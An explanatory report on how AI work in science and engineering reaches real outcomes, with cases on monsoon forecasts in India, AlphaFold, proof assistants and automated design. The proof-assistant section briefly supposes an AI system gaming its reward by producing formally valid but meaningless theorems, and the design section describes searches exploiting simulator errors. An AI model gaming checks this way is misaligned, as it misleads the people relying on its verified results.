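# How AI contributions to science and engineering design change real-world outcomes

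## How does applying known science differ from inventing a new design?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems put existing scientific knowledge into a form that a computer can check, calculate with or apply to a new case. Others specify something nobody has made before, such as a molecule, an alloy, a machine part or an algorithm. Both can change lives outside the laboratory, but they fail in different ways and reach the public by different routes.

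Established-knowledge work formalises or applies existing scientific knowledge, or computes results from it, without adding a new kind of artefact. Walker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, an essay on AI and scientific institutions, describes how Biomni, an AI agent from Stanford, used an established method to carry out a genome-wide association study in 20 minutes. Such a study searches for genetic variants associated with a disease and typically takes months of specialised statistical work. Novel design produces a specification for an artefact, molecule, material or algorithm that did not exist before and is meant to perform a function. For either kind of work, an outcome is a change in the world outside research, such as lives saved, costs cut or energy supplied. Papers, patents and benchmark scores may lead to outcomes but do not count as outcomes themselves.

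### Two meanings of "formalise"

Mathematicians formalise a result by writing its statement and proof in a language strict enough for a program called a proof assistant to check every step. Engineers and natural scientists more often use "formalise" to mean turning knowledge into a model that computes answers.

The law of the inclined plane can be put into both checkable and computable form. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) retells how the Dutch physicist Simon Stevin derived the law from the impossibility of perpetual motion. A closed chain of balls hangs over a wedge with one long slope and one short, steep slope. The chain will not start turning by itself, so the many balls on the long slope must balance the few on the short one. Making this argument checkable means writing out the definitions, the premise about perpetual motion and each inference, so that a proof assistant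 can accept the proof or reject it at a particular line. Making the law computable means writing a function that takes a weight *W* and an angle *θ* and returns the pull needed to hold the load still, which is *W* sin *θ* if there is no friction. For a load of 1,000 newtons on a 30-degree slope, the function returns 500 newtons.

A checked proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises, such as a frictionless slope, hold in the real world. A computational model returns a number for every case, even when the number is wrong, so someone has to compare its output with measurements.

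Simon, who worked on economics, psychology and computing, argued that applying known science can produce new knowledge even when everything in the output was already in the input, because the consequences of correct premises can be very hard to find. Meteorologists have long had the right equations for the local behaviour of air, but they need computers to work out how vast numbers of variables interact from a complicated starting state. Much engineering is similar, in that each component obeys well-understood laws but it is hard to predict what the assembly will do. Simon also argued that simulation can help even where people understand the system poorly, because they usually want to predict only a few of its properties and can leave out most of its inner structure. That argument also allows for surrogate models, which are trained to approximate the output of a slower simulation or measurement.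 AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences, is a famous example.

### One purpose, many artefacts

Simon held that natural science concerns how things are, while engineering concerns how they ought to be to attain a goal. He described an artefact as an interface between an inner environment (its own substance and organisation) and an outer one (the surroundings in which it operates). Sundials of identical construction work well as clocks in Phoenix, less well in Boston and not at all in an Arctic winter.

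Designs with very different internal workings can serve the same goal. Simon's example is a device that counts to one thousand, which needs at least a thousand distinct states. A wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc has 1,080 states and a set of ten on-off switches has 1,024, so someone who only wants to count can use either. But a design also requires something real that can meet the goal. "Means for scratching diamonds" is only an objective until someone finds at least one material hard enough.

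Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, draws a similar distinction based on which way information flows. In passages from his book *Radical Abundance* quoted in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, he describes inquiry as moving upward from physical things, through many observations, to a theory, and design as moving downward from a concept, through detailed descriptions, to a physical thing. Having several viable candidates therefore means opposite things in science and design. In further extracts on Farnam Street, Drexler notes that if zoologists have three viable hypotheses about an elephant's ancestry, at least two are wrong, whereas if car engineers have three viable suspensions, presumably all three work, and a fourth reduces the risk to the project.

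In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, Vincenti (1993), an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, divides design into normal and radical design, whereas Simon and Drexler treat it as one thing. In normal design, the engineer knows at the outset how the device works and what its customary features are. Before the turbojet, aircraft engine designers took for granted that an engine would have pistons, burn petrol and run on a four-stroke cycle, with its cylinders set radially if cooled by air and in banks if cooled by liquid. They still had the hard problem, within narrow limits, of reducing weight and fuel use while increasing power. The builders of the first turbojets could take almost nothing for granted. They were doing radical design, in which the device's arrangement and even how it works are largely unknown, and the aim is something that functions well enough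 to deserve further development. Vincenti thought normal design made up by far the greater part of engineering.

Designs on both sides of his distinction can meet the definition of novel design above. A piston engine with a new cylinder head is new, but the first turbojet was new to a greater degree. When a company announces that an AI system has designed something "never seen before", the claim is nearly always true of the particular shape but much less often true of the type.

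### Knowing that and knowing how

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel memorial prize in economics, distinguishes two kinds of knowledge rather than two kinds of activity. Propositional knowledge is general and theoretical, while prescriptive knowledge is knowledge of technique. The Independent Institute's review of his book *The Gifts of Athena* gives the properties of atmospheric pressure as an example of the first and how to build a steam engine as an example of the second. Mokyr argues that precise measurement, controlled experiments and the demand for reproducible results improved the feedback between the two from the sixteenth century onward. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, gives the improvement of the steam engine as a typical result.

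Mokyr argued that innovations follow one another in a self-generating process only when people can explain why they work, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025). Part of the reason is that inventors who do not know why things work also do not know what cannot work, so they waste years on perpetual-motion machines or on making gold from base metals, examples that Postrel quotes from him in *When Knowledge Was Spread Around, So Was Prosperity*. If Mokyr is right, people can immediately use a working artefact that an AI system provides without an explanation, but they will find it harder to build further inventions on it.

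Some technique is never written down. Philosophers call it tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people cannot fully put into words. In one of Vincenti's case studies, mechanics who put flush rivets in the aluminium skins of aircraft developed a feel for how much pressure to apply. Scientists have similar knowledge. Walker draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that experimenters who physically manipulate causes gain intuitions that pure theorists lack. When Hans Christian Ørsted saw a compass needle move near an electric current during a lecture demonstration in 1820, he knew his apparatus well enough not to dismiss it. An AI system that learns from text and data can learn only the part of this knowledge that somebody wrote down or measured. The amount left out surely varies a great deal by field, and it should be greatest where production depends on manual skill.

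### What counts as an error

A theory must hold everywhere in its domain. Newton's laws give exact predictions for motion at any speed, so precise observations could expose their flaws. Drexler notes that one failed prediction can refute a theory with a long record of success, whereas a design concept can be validated by a single working design after any number of failures.

An engineer can design around a prediction error that a scientist would need to explain. Drexler imagines predictions that may be off by 10 per cent for reasons nobody understands, which an engineer can handle by adding a 50 per cent margin. Suppose a hook must carry 1,000 newtons. The engineer sizes it so that the model predicts failure at 1,500. If the hook is 10 per cent weaker than predicted, it will fail at 1,350 newtons, which is still above the required load.

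A safety margin protects only against errors whose size someone can bound. Drexler sets demanding conditions for a predictable system: well-understood parts that interact predictably, margins against varying conditions, and modules that insulate one subsystem from another. He contrasts such systems with the weather, crystallising molecules and folding proteins, none of which an engineer designed to be predictable. A medicine falls between the two, because chemists design the molecule but it has to act inside a body that nobody designed. No one can simply make it 50 per cent stronger to be safe. Ordinary use is also poor evidence of a margin. Simon observed that a bridge in normal service behaves as a smooth level surface, and its materials show their properties only when someone overloads it.

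The philosopher of technology Joseph Pitt (2001) argues in *What Engineers Know* that engineering knowledge is more reliable than scientific knowledge. His reason is that scientific knowledge is bound to theories, which scientists replace, while engineering knowledge is specific to tasks and accumulates in reference books. A good table of stress calculations does outlive many theories, but partly because it has a narrower scope. Its users have to stay within the materials and conditions it covers, or, in Pitt's phrase, factor in the contingencies.

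Tolerance for failed attempts matters a great deal for AI because a program can generate thousands of candidates. Whether this helps depends on the evaluator, meaning the test, simulation or experiment that shows whether a candidate works. Walker reports Google DeepMind's own analysis of 200 candidate solutions from Aletheia, its mathematical research agent, in which 68.5 per cent were fundamentally flawed and 6.5 per cent, or 13, were meaningfully correct. That is a good yield if checking is quick and inexpensive, but it would be far too low if each check required a clinical trial. Most of the remaining candidates were technically correct but missed the point of the problem, and the same can happen to any design that passes a test which measures the wrong thing.

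### Where the line blurs

One objection to these distinctions is that working engineers and scientists do some of each other's work. Vincenti conceded that there is no sharp line between normal and radical design. Engineers also produce science, as when aeronautical engineers who lacked an adequate theory of propellers systematically varied the dimensions and measured how each version performed. Physicists, in turn, had to engineer the Large Hadron Collider, with its superconducting magnets and ten-thousand-ton detectors, to study particles.

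Theory does not always come first. It did in agriculture, where, according to Postrel, scientists discovered the role of nitrogen before soil scientists and chemists developed synthetic fertilisers. But Hammack (2021) says that the builders of Sainte-Chapelle in Paris and the 500 chapels and cathedrals of medieval France had no scientific or mathematical knowledge. That is a little strong, since masons used practical geometry, but they certainly had no theory of stress. Only a small fraction of the cathedrals collapsed in service, and only after centuries of weathering and neglect.

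Drexler's reply, quoted in Futurismic's *Science vs. engineering*, is to classify a project by its intended result rather than its mix of activities. He calls it science if people want a better model of what exists, and engineering if they want a new product, process or design method. This works well for projects with one clear aim, but less well for a general-purpose AI system, which may both analyse genomes and draft circuits. For AI it is safer to classify each contribution by what it produced, and to accept that some projects will contribute to both science and engineering.

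### From a result to an outcome

A design passes through roughly six stages before it changes anything outside research: idea, specification, prototype, validation, production and adoption. The idea behind the eighteenth-century ship's clock, for example, was to keep the home port's time at sea, so that sailors could work out their longitude by comparing it with local noon.

A specification has to include the accuracy the clock needs and the plans for building it. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so an error of four seconds shifts the computed position by about one nautical mile at the equator. A clock that gains three seconds a day will put the navigator more than 30 miles off after six weeks. To get from the accuracy requirement to dimensioned plans, the designer follows the process that Vincenti describes, which is to lay out a tentative arrangement, check it by analysis or test, modify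 it, and repeat. The prototype is one working clock. Validation is the physical testing, trials and certification that a design must pass before use, which for the clock means months on a rolling ship. In production, workshops other than the inventor's have to make copies at a price that somebody will pay, and the plans may have to change if the workshops find the clock difficult to make. Adoption comes last, when shipowners buy the clock and navigators learn to rely on it, and the outcome is fewer wrecks.

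An AI system that outputs a design has reached the specification. Four stages remain, and most of them involve materials, other people or both.

Work that applies established knowledge can reach users sooner than a new design can. A better weather forecast needs no factory, so farmers and pilots can use it the day it is ready, provided that they trust it. Established knowledge also speeds up design. The Wright brothers used theoretical analysis and experiments to choose among possible aircraft, while their French contemporaries, who had little interest in theory, had to test theirs in flight. A good simulation likewise rules out bad candidates before anyone builds them, so it replaces some prototypes, though rarely the final trials.

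### The counterfactual effect

An AI system may contribute to a real outcome but have little effect on it, because the same result might have happened anyway. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with the AI contribution and what would have happened without it.

Imagine that an AI system designs a water filter that goes into use in 2030 and prevents 1,000 deaths a year, or 10,000 by 2040. If a human team would have had an equally good filter in use by 2033, the AI brought the benefit forward by three years, so its effect is 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 lives saved. If people would have used an older filter during those three years that prevents 600 of the same deaths each year, the effect falls to 3 × 400 = 1,200. And if the only factory able to make the new membrane would open in 2033 either way, the earlier design saves no additional lives, because the filter can't reach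 anyone before then.

Every estimate of a contribution's effect depends on a guess about what others would have done without it, because nobody can observe that world. The difference between theories and designs helps a little with this guess. Rival scientists who study the same phenomenon are looking for the same answer, so the question is how soon one of them would have found it. Many designs can serve the same purpose, so even if no one else would ever have designed a particular water filter, a different one might have worked as well. The filter should therefore be compared with the next-best way of getting clean water.

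### Three questions for any AI contribution

The principle behind Biomni's genome study was already known, since geneticists had established the method long before. For some other results, the principle was not known. Kosmos, an autonomous research system from FutureHouse and Edison Scientific, linked cardiac fibrosis to a class of metabolic pathways, and Walker reports that specialists confirmed the connection. If the link was new to science, it was a discovery, and it counts as neither applied science nor a new design until someone computes with it or builds on it.

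Whether the artefact was already known is a matter of degree, as it was with Vincenti's engines. Rocket engines whose geometry software generates are new shapes of a familiar machine. A proof or a genome analysis may involve no artefact. Where there is one, it helps to ask what a competent engineer in the field would have taken for granted about it before the AI system started.

AI contributions differ in who or what verified them. In February 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth published an account of how Claude Opus, a model from the company Anthropic, had found a construction for an open problem in graph theory that he had been working on. The model succeeded after 14 failed attempts, and Knuth wrote the proof himself. Readers can check that proof without trusting Knuth or the model. A design that has passed only its developer's own simulation is less well verified, because it hasn't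 been tested against anything the simulation leaves out.

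## What has AI achieved by putting established science into computable form?

AI has most clearly used established science to make slow calculations faster. Researchers have followed two cases well beyond benchmark tests. In 2025, forecasts built partly on AI weather models reached 38 million Indian farmers, and between 31 and 52 per cent of those surveyed afterwards had changed their planting decisions. AlphaFold led biologists to study previously neglected proteins, but researchers have not yet detected an effect on early drug research.

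### How a surrogate model works

Suppose an engineer wants to know the lift of a wing for any combination of speed, angle and thickness. A conventional simulation divides the surrounding air into millions of small cells and solves the equations of fluid flow repeatedly in all of them, because the flow in each cell depends on the flow in its neighbours. Say one run takes ten hours.

To build a surrogate, the engineer chooses a range for each input and runs the simulation on 1,000 combinations spread across those ranges. Each run computes the lift *y* for one set of inputs *x*. The engineer then sets up a neural network, which is a long formula *f*(*x*) for predicting *y*, with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. Training software measures the error, typically as the average of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)² over all the examples, and works out whether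 a small increase in each weight would raise or lower it. The software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Finally, the engineer tests the network on simulation runs left out of training, because a network can fit its examples closely and still do badly on new cases.

The trained network is fast because it doesn't solve any equations. It performs a fixed series of multiplications and additions, which might take a hundredth of a second. Producing the training examples takes far longer, since 1,000 simulations of ten hours each come to 10,000 hours. An engineer with only 200 wings to assess would do better to simulate them all, which takes 2,000 hours. For 100,000 wings, simulation would take a million hours and the surrogate a little over 10,000, including the training examples, so the surrogate makes the project about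 100 times faster. Each prediction is 3.6 million times faster than a simulation, so a published speed-up that counts only the prediction greatly overstates the saving on a real project.

The training examples can come from measurements instead of simulations. AlphaFold's developers trained it on protein structures determined by experiment, and developers of AI weather models train them on decades of reconstructed past weather.

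Surrogates are least reliable in conditions unlike their training data. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, regard interpolation from large quantities of data as the strength of learned models, and expect people to keep an advantage where data are sparse. In the wing example, lift rises steadily with the wing's angle until, often at around 15 degrees, the air separates from the upper surface and the lift drops, which is called a stall. A surrogate trained on angles up to 10 degrees has no example of the drop, so it will probably predict that lift keeps rising, and the engineer will not be able to tell from the output that the prediction is wrong. The simulation may still show the stall because it contains the equations.

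A surrogate also inherits faults from its training data and from the target its developers chose. Most AI weather models learn rainfall from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that has known shortcomings for rain, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). Developers typically train these models to minimise average error over the whole globe and over periods shorter than a day. Nobody optimised them to predict the yearly change from dry season to monsoon, which many farmers most want to know about.

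### How often AI beats the method it replaces

Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, gathered 2,507 comparisons in 27 disciplines from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025. Each comparison tests two methods on the same task and data, and reports how well they predicted and how much computing resources they used. A method counts as AI only if it relies on a neural network, so random forests and logistic regression are classed as traditional statistics. Simulations and equation solvers are classed as scientific computing.

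The main results rest on the 1,122 comparisons in which AI replaced a method of another kind. Most of the others compare methods from the same family, such as an older neural network and a newer one. What AI achieved depended heavily on what it replaced:

| AI replaced | Comparisons | Better and cheaper | Better but dearer | Worse but cheaper | Worse and dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific computing | 297 | 41.1% | 6.7% | 44.8% | 7.4% |
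| Traditional statistics | 825 | 13.9% | 59.6% | 2.8% | 23.6% |

AI, then, nearly always needed less computation than conventional scientific computing, but it was slightly more likely than not to be less accurate. One neural network estimated the properties of gravitational-wave sources about 10,000 times faster than the standard method, with an average error of 22 per cent rather than 18. An astronomer who has to point a telescope within seconds might accept the larger error, but it would probably not be acceptable in the final catalogue.

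Only 137 of the comparisons with scientific computing gave times as numbers. In those, AI was about 614 times faster on average, and the median was about 330. The average is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few enormous speed-ups. Some papers measured only the time to produce an answer and others the time to train the model, so the figure of 614 is a poor guide to the time saved on a whole project like the wing.

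AI usually predicted better than traditional statistics but needed about ten times as much computation. Few people would mind if a one-second calculation took ten seconds instead. It is more worrying that in 23.6 per cent of cases AI needed more computation and predicted no better. In one of them, a neural network for predicting the heat given off by spent nuclear fuel took 32 times as long to train as a statistical method, and its average error was 5.56, compared with 4.28 for the statistical method. The share of such cases has hardly changed since 2016.

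Engineering had the worst record, with AI both worse and more expensive in 23 of 59 cases (39.0 per cent). With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 52 per cent. The category is narrower than its name suggests. It covers control systems, robotics, industrial engineering and manufacturing, while Manso and colleagues put fluid dynamics, materials and nuclear engineering under physical modelling. In physical modelling, which is more relevant to someone who designs wings or alloys, AI was better and cheaper in 21.7 per cent of cases and worse and more expensive in another 21.7 per cent.

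The methods that AI had to beat only partly explain the difference between fields. Earth and space science has almost the same mix of older methods as physical modelling, yet AI was better and cheaper there in 38.3 per cent of cases. Weather and similar phenomena may be easier to learn because they follow strong physical regularities and scientists have recorded them for decades.

AI has improved relative to conventional scientific computing. It gave better results with less computation in 22.2 per cent of comparisons before 2012 and in 49.5 per cent from 2020 to 2024, although it was still less accurate in about 41 per cent of the recent comparisons. AI did best when researchers kept the old method and added AI to one part of it, giving better results with less computation in 55 of 79 such cases (69.6 per cent). The sample is small and the tasks differ, but both cases below use this approach.

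These percentages cover only published attempts. Researchers who build a neural network usually choose which older method to test it against, and they have less reason to write a paper when it loses. Manso and colleagues checked whether papers were more likely to give numerical costs when AI had predicted well, and found no link. But when they kept only the comparisons with numerical costs, the share in which AI was both worse and more expensive fell from 19.3 to 10.8 per cent. AI's results do seem to be related to what researchers choose to measure. The success rate among all attempts, published or not, is probably lower than 41.1 per cent. However, the collection stops in early 2025, so it leaves out the newest models.

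### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

An AI weather model learns from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead. It then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, extending the forecast to days ahead. These models now match or exceed the best physics-based forecasts while using a fraction of the computing power, according to *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026). Many are also free to download and adapt, so a university group can run them without a weather service's supercomputer.

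In 2025 that paper's research team, mostly at the University of Chicago, supplied forecasts to a programme run by India's agriculture ministry. Farmers who sow after the first rain may lose the crop if a dry spell follows, but waiting too long shortens the growing season. The India Meteorological Department already predicted, several weeks ahead, when the monsoon would reach Kerala in the far south, but that date has little correlation with when the rains start elsewhere. It also published maps of the monsoon's progress over the next one to three days, too late for farmers to buy seed or choose a crop.

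Aitken and colleagues defined monsoon onset as the first wet spell not soon followed by a long dry one, and asked what farmers would have expected without a forecast. The usual baseline is the historical record, but farmers also know whether the rain has come yet. Near 18 degrees north, the record gives a 9 per cent chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June. If it has not started by that date, the years in which it came earlier no longer count. The team's statistical model, which contains no AI, makes this correction and raises the chance to 42 per cent. The two figures imply that the monsoon starts after 26 June in roughly one year in five (0.09 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.21).

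On their own, the AI models could not reliably beat the statistical model. The raw forecasts from NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with neural networks, were overconfident, and even after correction the AI forecasts did not clearly improve on the statistical model at longer lead times. Part of the difficulty is that the definition of onset rules out a dry spell in the following month. Predicting onset 15 days ahead therefore requires a 45-day rainfall forecast, and no current AI model can provide a useful one. The team instead blended the statistical model with NeuralGCM and a purely data-driven model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The blend gives an AI prediction of rain more weight at times of year when a wet spell is likely to last.

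Aitken and colleagues measured skill mainly with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better. A 70 per cent forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. Over 2000 to 2024, the blend improved on the statistical model by about 15 per cent one week ahead. The gain shrank with lead time but lasted out to four weeks. In an older test period, 1965 to 1978, the gains were smaller and lasted three weeks. In 2025, the forecasts scored about 20 per cent better than the historical record, but that season was unusual, and they consider the historical record too easy a benchmark. Still, the blend correctly predicted the season's most important surprise, a pause of about 20 days in the monsoon's northward advance.

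The ministry texted the forecasts to 38,845,214 farmers in 13 states. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, citing a minister's written reply to parliament, reports that call centres then telephoned farmers in two of the states, Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. Between 31 and 52 per cent of those farmers had adjusted their decisions, mostly about preparing land and when to sow.

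Aitken and colleagues argue that decisions are a better measure of a forecast's value than harvests. A cautious farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy drought-tolerant seed with a lower expected yield, and be better off for the security even if the harvest is smaller. One season's yields cannot show whether that was a good choice. This is fair, but a changed decision counts in the forecast's favour only if the forecast caused it. Farmers also change their plans after looking at the sky or talking to their neighbours, and those surveyed by a government call centre may report a change because they want to be helpful. Isolating the forecast's effect would require comparing the recipients with similar farmers who got no message.

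Earlier research makes it likely that the forecasts had some effect. Randomised experiments have found that forecasts change what farmers do, and Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that farmers who learned the season would be shorter than they expected cultivated less land. In Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*, the economist Michael Kremer says that AI forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. Kremer helped design the forecast, so he is not a neutral judge, and nobody has measured that return for the 2025 season. But his claim is more plausible than it sounds, because a text message costs so little that even a small average gain per farmer would be enough.

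The AI made less difference than the programme as a whole, because without it the ministry could have sent out the statistical forecast through the same channel. A pilot in 2024 had already sent seasonal rainfall forecasts to 8.6 million farmers. The AI's contribution was its improvement over the statistical model, which was most useful in the last week or two before the rains.

India's weather service has since adopted the approach. In May 2026 it launched its own forecasts of monsoon onset for 3,196 blocks (sub-districts) in 15 states and one union territory, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026). It issues them every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead, and the minister for earth sciences put their error at four days. In July, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) described a late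 and erratic monsoon in this first season, when weak local advice and a lack of irrigation still left smallholders with little time to sow. The Chicago group is now testing AI models for East and West Africa, and *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* says 30 countries should eventually benefit from the wider project.

### What AlphaFold changed

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the cell and which drugs can attach to it. Finding one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Laboratories published around 130,000 distinct structures in about five decades. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and the developers have made more than 200 million of its predicted structures freely available.

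Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared scientists whose work builds on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology and with those who had adopted other leading methods. Users published only 2.5 per cent more papers. AlphaFold work was between 22.6 and 34.2 per cent more likely than ordinary structural biology to be cited in a patent, about the same advantage as other leading methods had. Papers that cite AlphaFold were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers and laboratories that used it saw no significant increase in clinical citations across all their work.

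Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that these comparisons cannot show that AlphaFold caused the differences. They infer use from citations, and scientists who cite AlphaFold may have had more money or ambition to begin with. Google DeepMind also supported the study, although Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in Science* states that the lab kept full control of the methodology. The lab's own commentary, *AI and science are colliding*, is restrained, calling the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

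Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, avoided part of this problem by comparing proteins instead of people. Of some 570,000 well-catalogued proteins, only 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. The predictions added little for those proteins but supplied structures for the rest almost at once. If AlphaFold affects research, work on the two groups should grow at similar rates before 2021, and work on the proteins without experimental structures should grow faster afterwards.

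Both things happened. Basic research on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers, and the gap reached 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. For example, if papers on solved proteins grew by 10 per cent, a relative rise of 22 per cent would mean that papers on unsolved proteins grew by 34 per cent (1.10 × 1.22 ≈ 1.34). By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to an unrelated event in 2021.

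Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions to finish experiments more easily, not to replace them. Laboratories deposited new structures at the same rate or slightly faster after its release. In X-ray crystallography, biologists fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and reconstruct its shape from the pattern of scattered rays, which is much easier if they start from a similar known structure. Among proteins with no known relative, just under half of the reconstructions used this method before AlphaFold, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points.

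The steady total casts doubt on Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's finding that scientists who build on AlphaFold submit 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures. If AlphaFold had caused such a large increase among its many users, the total should have risen noticeably. More likely, productive scientists adopted AlphaFold first, as a study of scientists' careers cited by Hill and Stein found.

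Experiments also remain necessary because the predictions are incomplete and sometimes wrong. AlphaFold typically predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need the shape it takes with a particular molecule attached. Hill and Stein describe a check of about 100 proteins in which roughly 10 per cent of the building blocks that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully wrong positions.

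The effect has not been detected in early drug discovery. One of the first steps in finding a drug is to test whether small molecules attach to the target protein. Hill and Stein found no significant increase in such tests on previously unsolved proteins up to 2024, but the estimate is imprecise and the data exclude tests that pharmaceutical companies kept private. They think the most likely reason is that a structure is not enough, and that biologists must first find out what a protein does and whether it plays a part in a disease. They doubt that biologists had already solved the structures of most proteins worth targeting, because by one estimate drugs could act on up to 4,500 human proteins and approved drugs target only about 15 per cent of them. Research on how the newly predicted proteins relate to disease has grown sharply since 2023. If Hill and Stein's explanation is right, drug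 discovery may follow in some years' time, with clinical trials after that.

### What a proof assistant checks

Unlike a surrogate model, which gives approximate answers without a guarantee, a proof assistant gives an exact guarantee about a narrower question. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the steps or how many earlier attempts failed.

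Formal proof checking suits AI systems well because the proof assistant's kernel rejects every invalid attempt with very little computation. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that has done well on problems from international mathematics competitions, works with a proof assistant. If Aletheia had been required to write its solutions formally, most of the flawed ones that its developers had to weed out would never have reached a human reader.

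The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose someone uses those numbers to prove that an aircraft's remaining fuel, defined as the fuel loaded minus the fuel burned, never falls below zero. Lean will accept the proof, but the theorem holds for every aircraft, including one that runs out of fuel mid-flight. An AI system rewarded for proofs that pass could easily produce statements of this kind, so a person who understands the subject still has to read the definitions and the final statement, and should also check which unproved assumptions the proof depends on. The kernel also does not assess whether a theorem is new or worth having.

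Machine-checked proofs reach practice most directly when they concern something people already use, such as software. If engineers prove that a railway signalling program can never show green to two trains on a collision course, the railway can install it and rely on it more than on one that has only passed tests. The proof covers only the program and the track layout that the engineers described, not a corroded relay or a siding missing from the plan.

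A theorem in pure mathematics usually needs many more steps to reach practical use. Imagine an AI system that proves that a certain shortcut in fluid simulations never adds more than 1 per cent to the error. Someone who writes simulation software has to notice the result, check that its conditions match real cases, program the shortcut and test it. Engineers get faster answers only after all of that, and people outside research benefit only if those answers lead to a better wing. The counterfactual effect could also be small, because engineers often use a numerical method for years before anyone proves that it works. The proof then mainly shows them how far they can trust it.

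## Can AI design machines, chips and software that are new and work?

AI systems have designed software and parts of chips that Google runs in production, and a program built from coded engineering rules has designed rocket engines that fired successfully. Language models can design small machines such as latches and clamps, but in tests published in October 2026, the strongest model solved only a third of the most complex tasks, and only in simulation.

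### The design loop

In almost all automated design, a generator proposes candidates, an evaluator tests them, and the generator revises the best ones for another round. Human inventors do much the same, but slowly. James Dyson went through 5,127 prototypes before he brought his first dual-cyclone vacuum cleaner to market (Yong and Camburn, 2026, *Predictive Prototyping*). Testing that many would take 14 years at one a day, but under an hour and a half for a program that tested one a second.

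A fast evaluator is of little use if it passes bad designs. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, and the evaluator passes all of those but also 1 per cent of the failures. Out of 100,000 candidates, it will pass 100 good designs and 999 bad ones, so only about one in eleven of the designs it passes works. Generating ten times as many candidates produces ten times as many of both, so that proportion stays the same. Cutting the rate of false passes to 0.01 per cent leaves about ten bad designs from the original 100,000 candidates, and about 91 per cent of the designs that pass then work.

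Real searches can do worse than this, because the generator builds on whatever scored well. If a simulation lets two solid parts slide through each other, a long enough search will probably find a machine that depends on that error. The final test is always physical use, or a clinical trial for a designed drug, and every earlier test is a cheaper substitute.

Yong and Camburn showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sketches of 12 designs that people had already built, and asked it to estimate each design's cost and performance. With access to a database of hobby projects, the model was more accurate than individual experts or the average of 30 experts. Averaging repeated answers from the model improved its accuracy further. But averaging reduces only random error, so if a model always underestimates the friction in a gear train, the average of 30 answers will also be too low.

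### Topology optimisation

Engineers have used topology optimisation for decades, and its standard form involves no machine learning. To design a bracket, an engineer specifies the space it may fill, where it is fixed, the loads it must carry and how much material it may use. The software divides the space into small blocks and gives each a density *ρ* between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It evaluates the design with finite-element analysis, which calculates how far every block moves under the loads. It then shifts material from blocks that contribute little stiffness to blocks that contribute a lot, and repeats both steps until the shape stops changing.

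The software chooses the block densities *ρ* that minimise *fᵀu*, the loads multiplied by the displacements they cause, subject to *K*(*ρ*)*u* = *f* and a limit on total material. *K* is the stiffness of the whole part. Manufacturers can't make partly dense blocks, so the usual method makes a block's stiffness proportional to *ρ*³. A half-dense block then uses half the material of a full one but supplies only an eighth of the stiffness, which pushes the search towards blocks that are either full or empty.

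The results often look like bone, and few engineers would have drawn them by hand. But the evaluator tests designs only against the loads the engineer entered, so a bracket optimised for a downward pull may snap when someone knocks it sideways. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as reliable within restricted domains and notes that they do not learn from past designs. Yong and Camburn built one prototype on GPT-4o's advice, and it outperformed both a commercial product and a topology-optimised version. This is a single case, but it fits the idea that an optimiser can solve the stated problem very well and still miss improvements outside it.

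### Inverse design with generative models

Inverse design starts with the desired performance and generates shapes intended to deliver it, whereas a conventional search starts with a shape and calculates its performance. In *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability*, de Campos, Drygala and colleagues (2026) built inverse design systems for airfoils (the cross-sections of wings) and for combustors, in which fuel burns inside a gas turbine. They trained the airfoil system on simulations and the combustor system on measurements.

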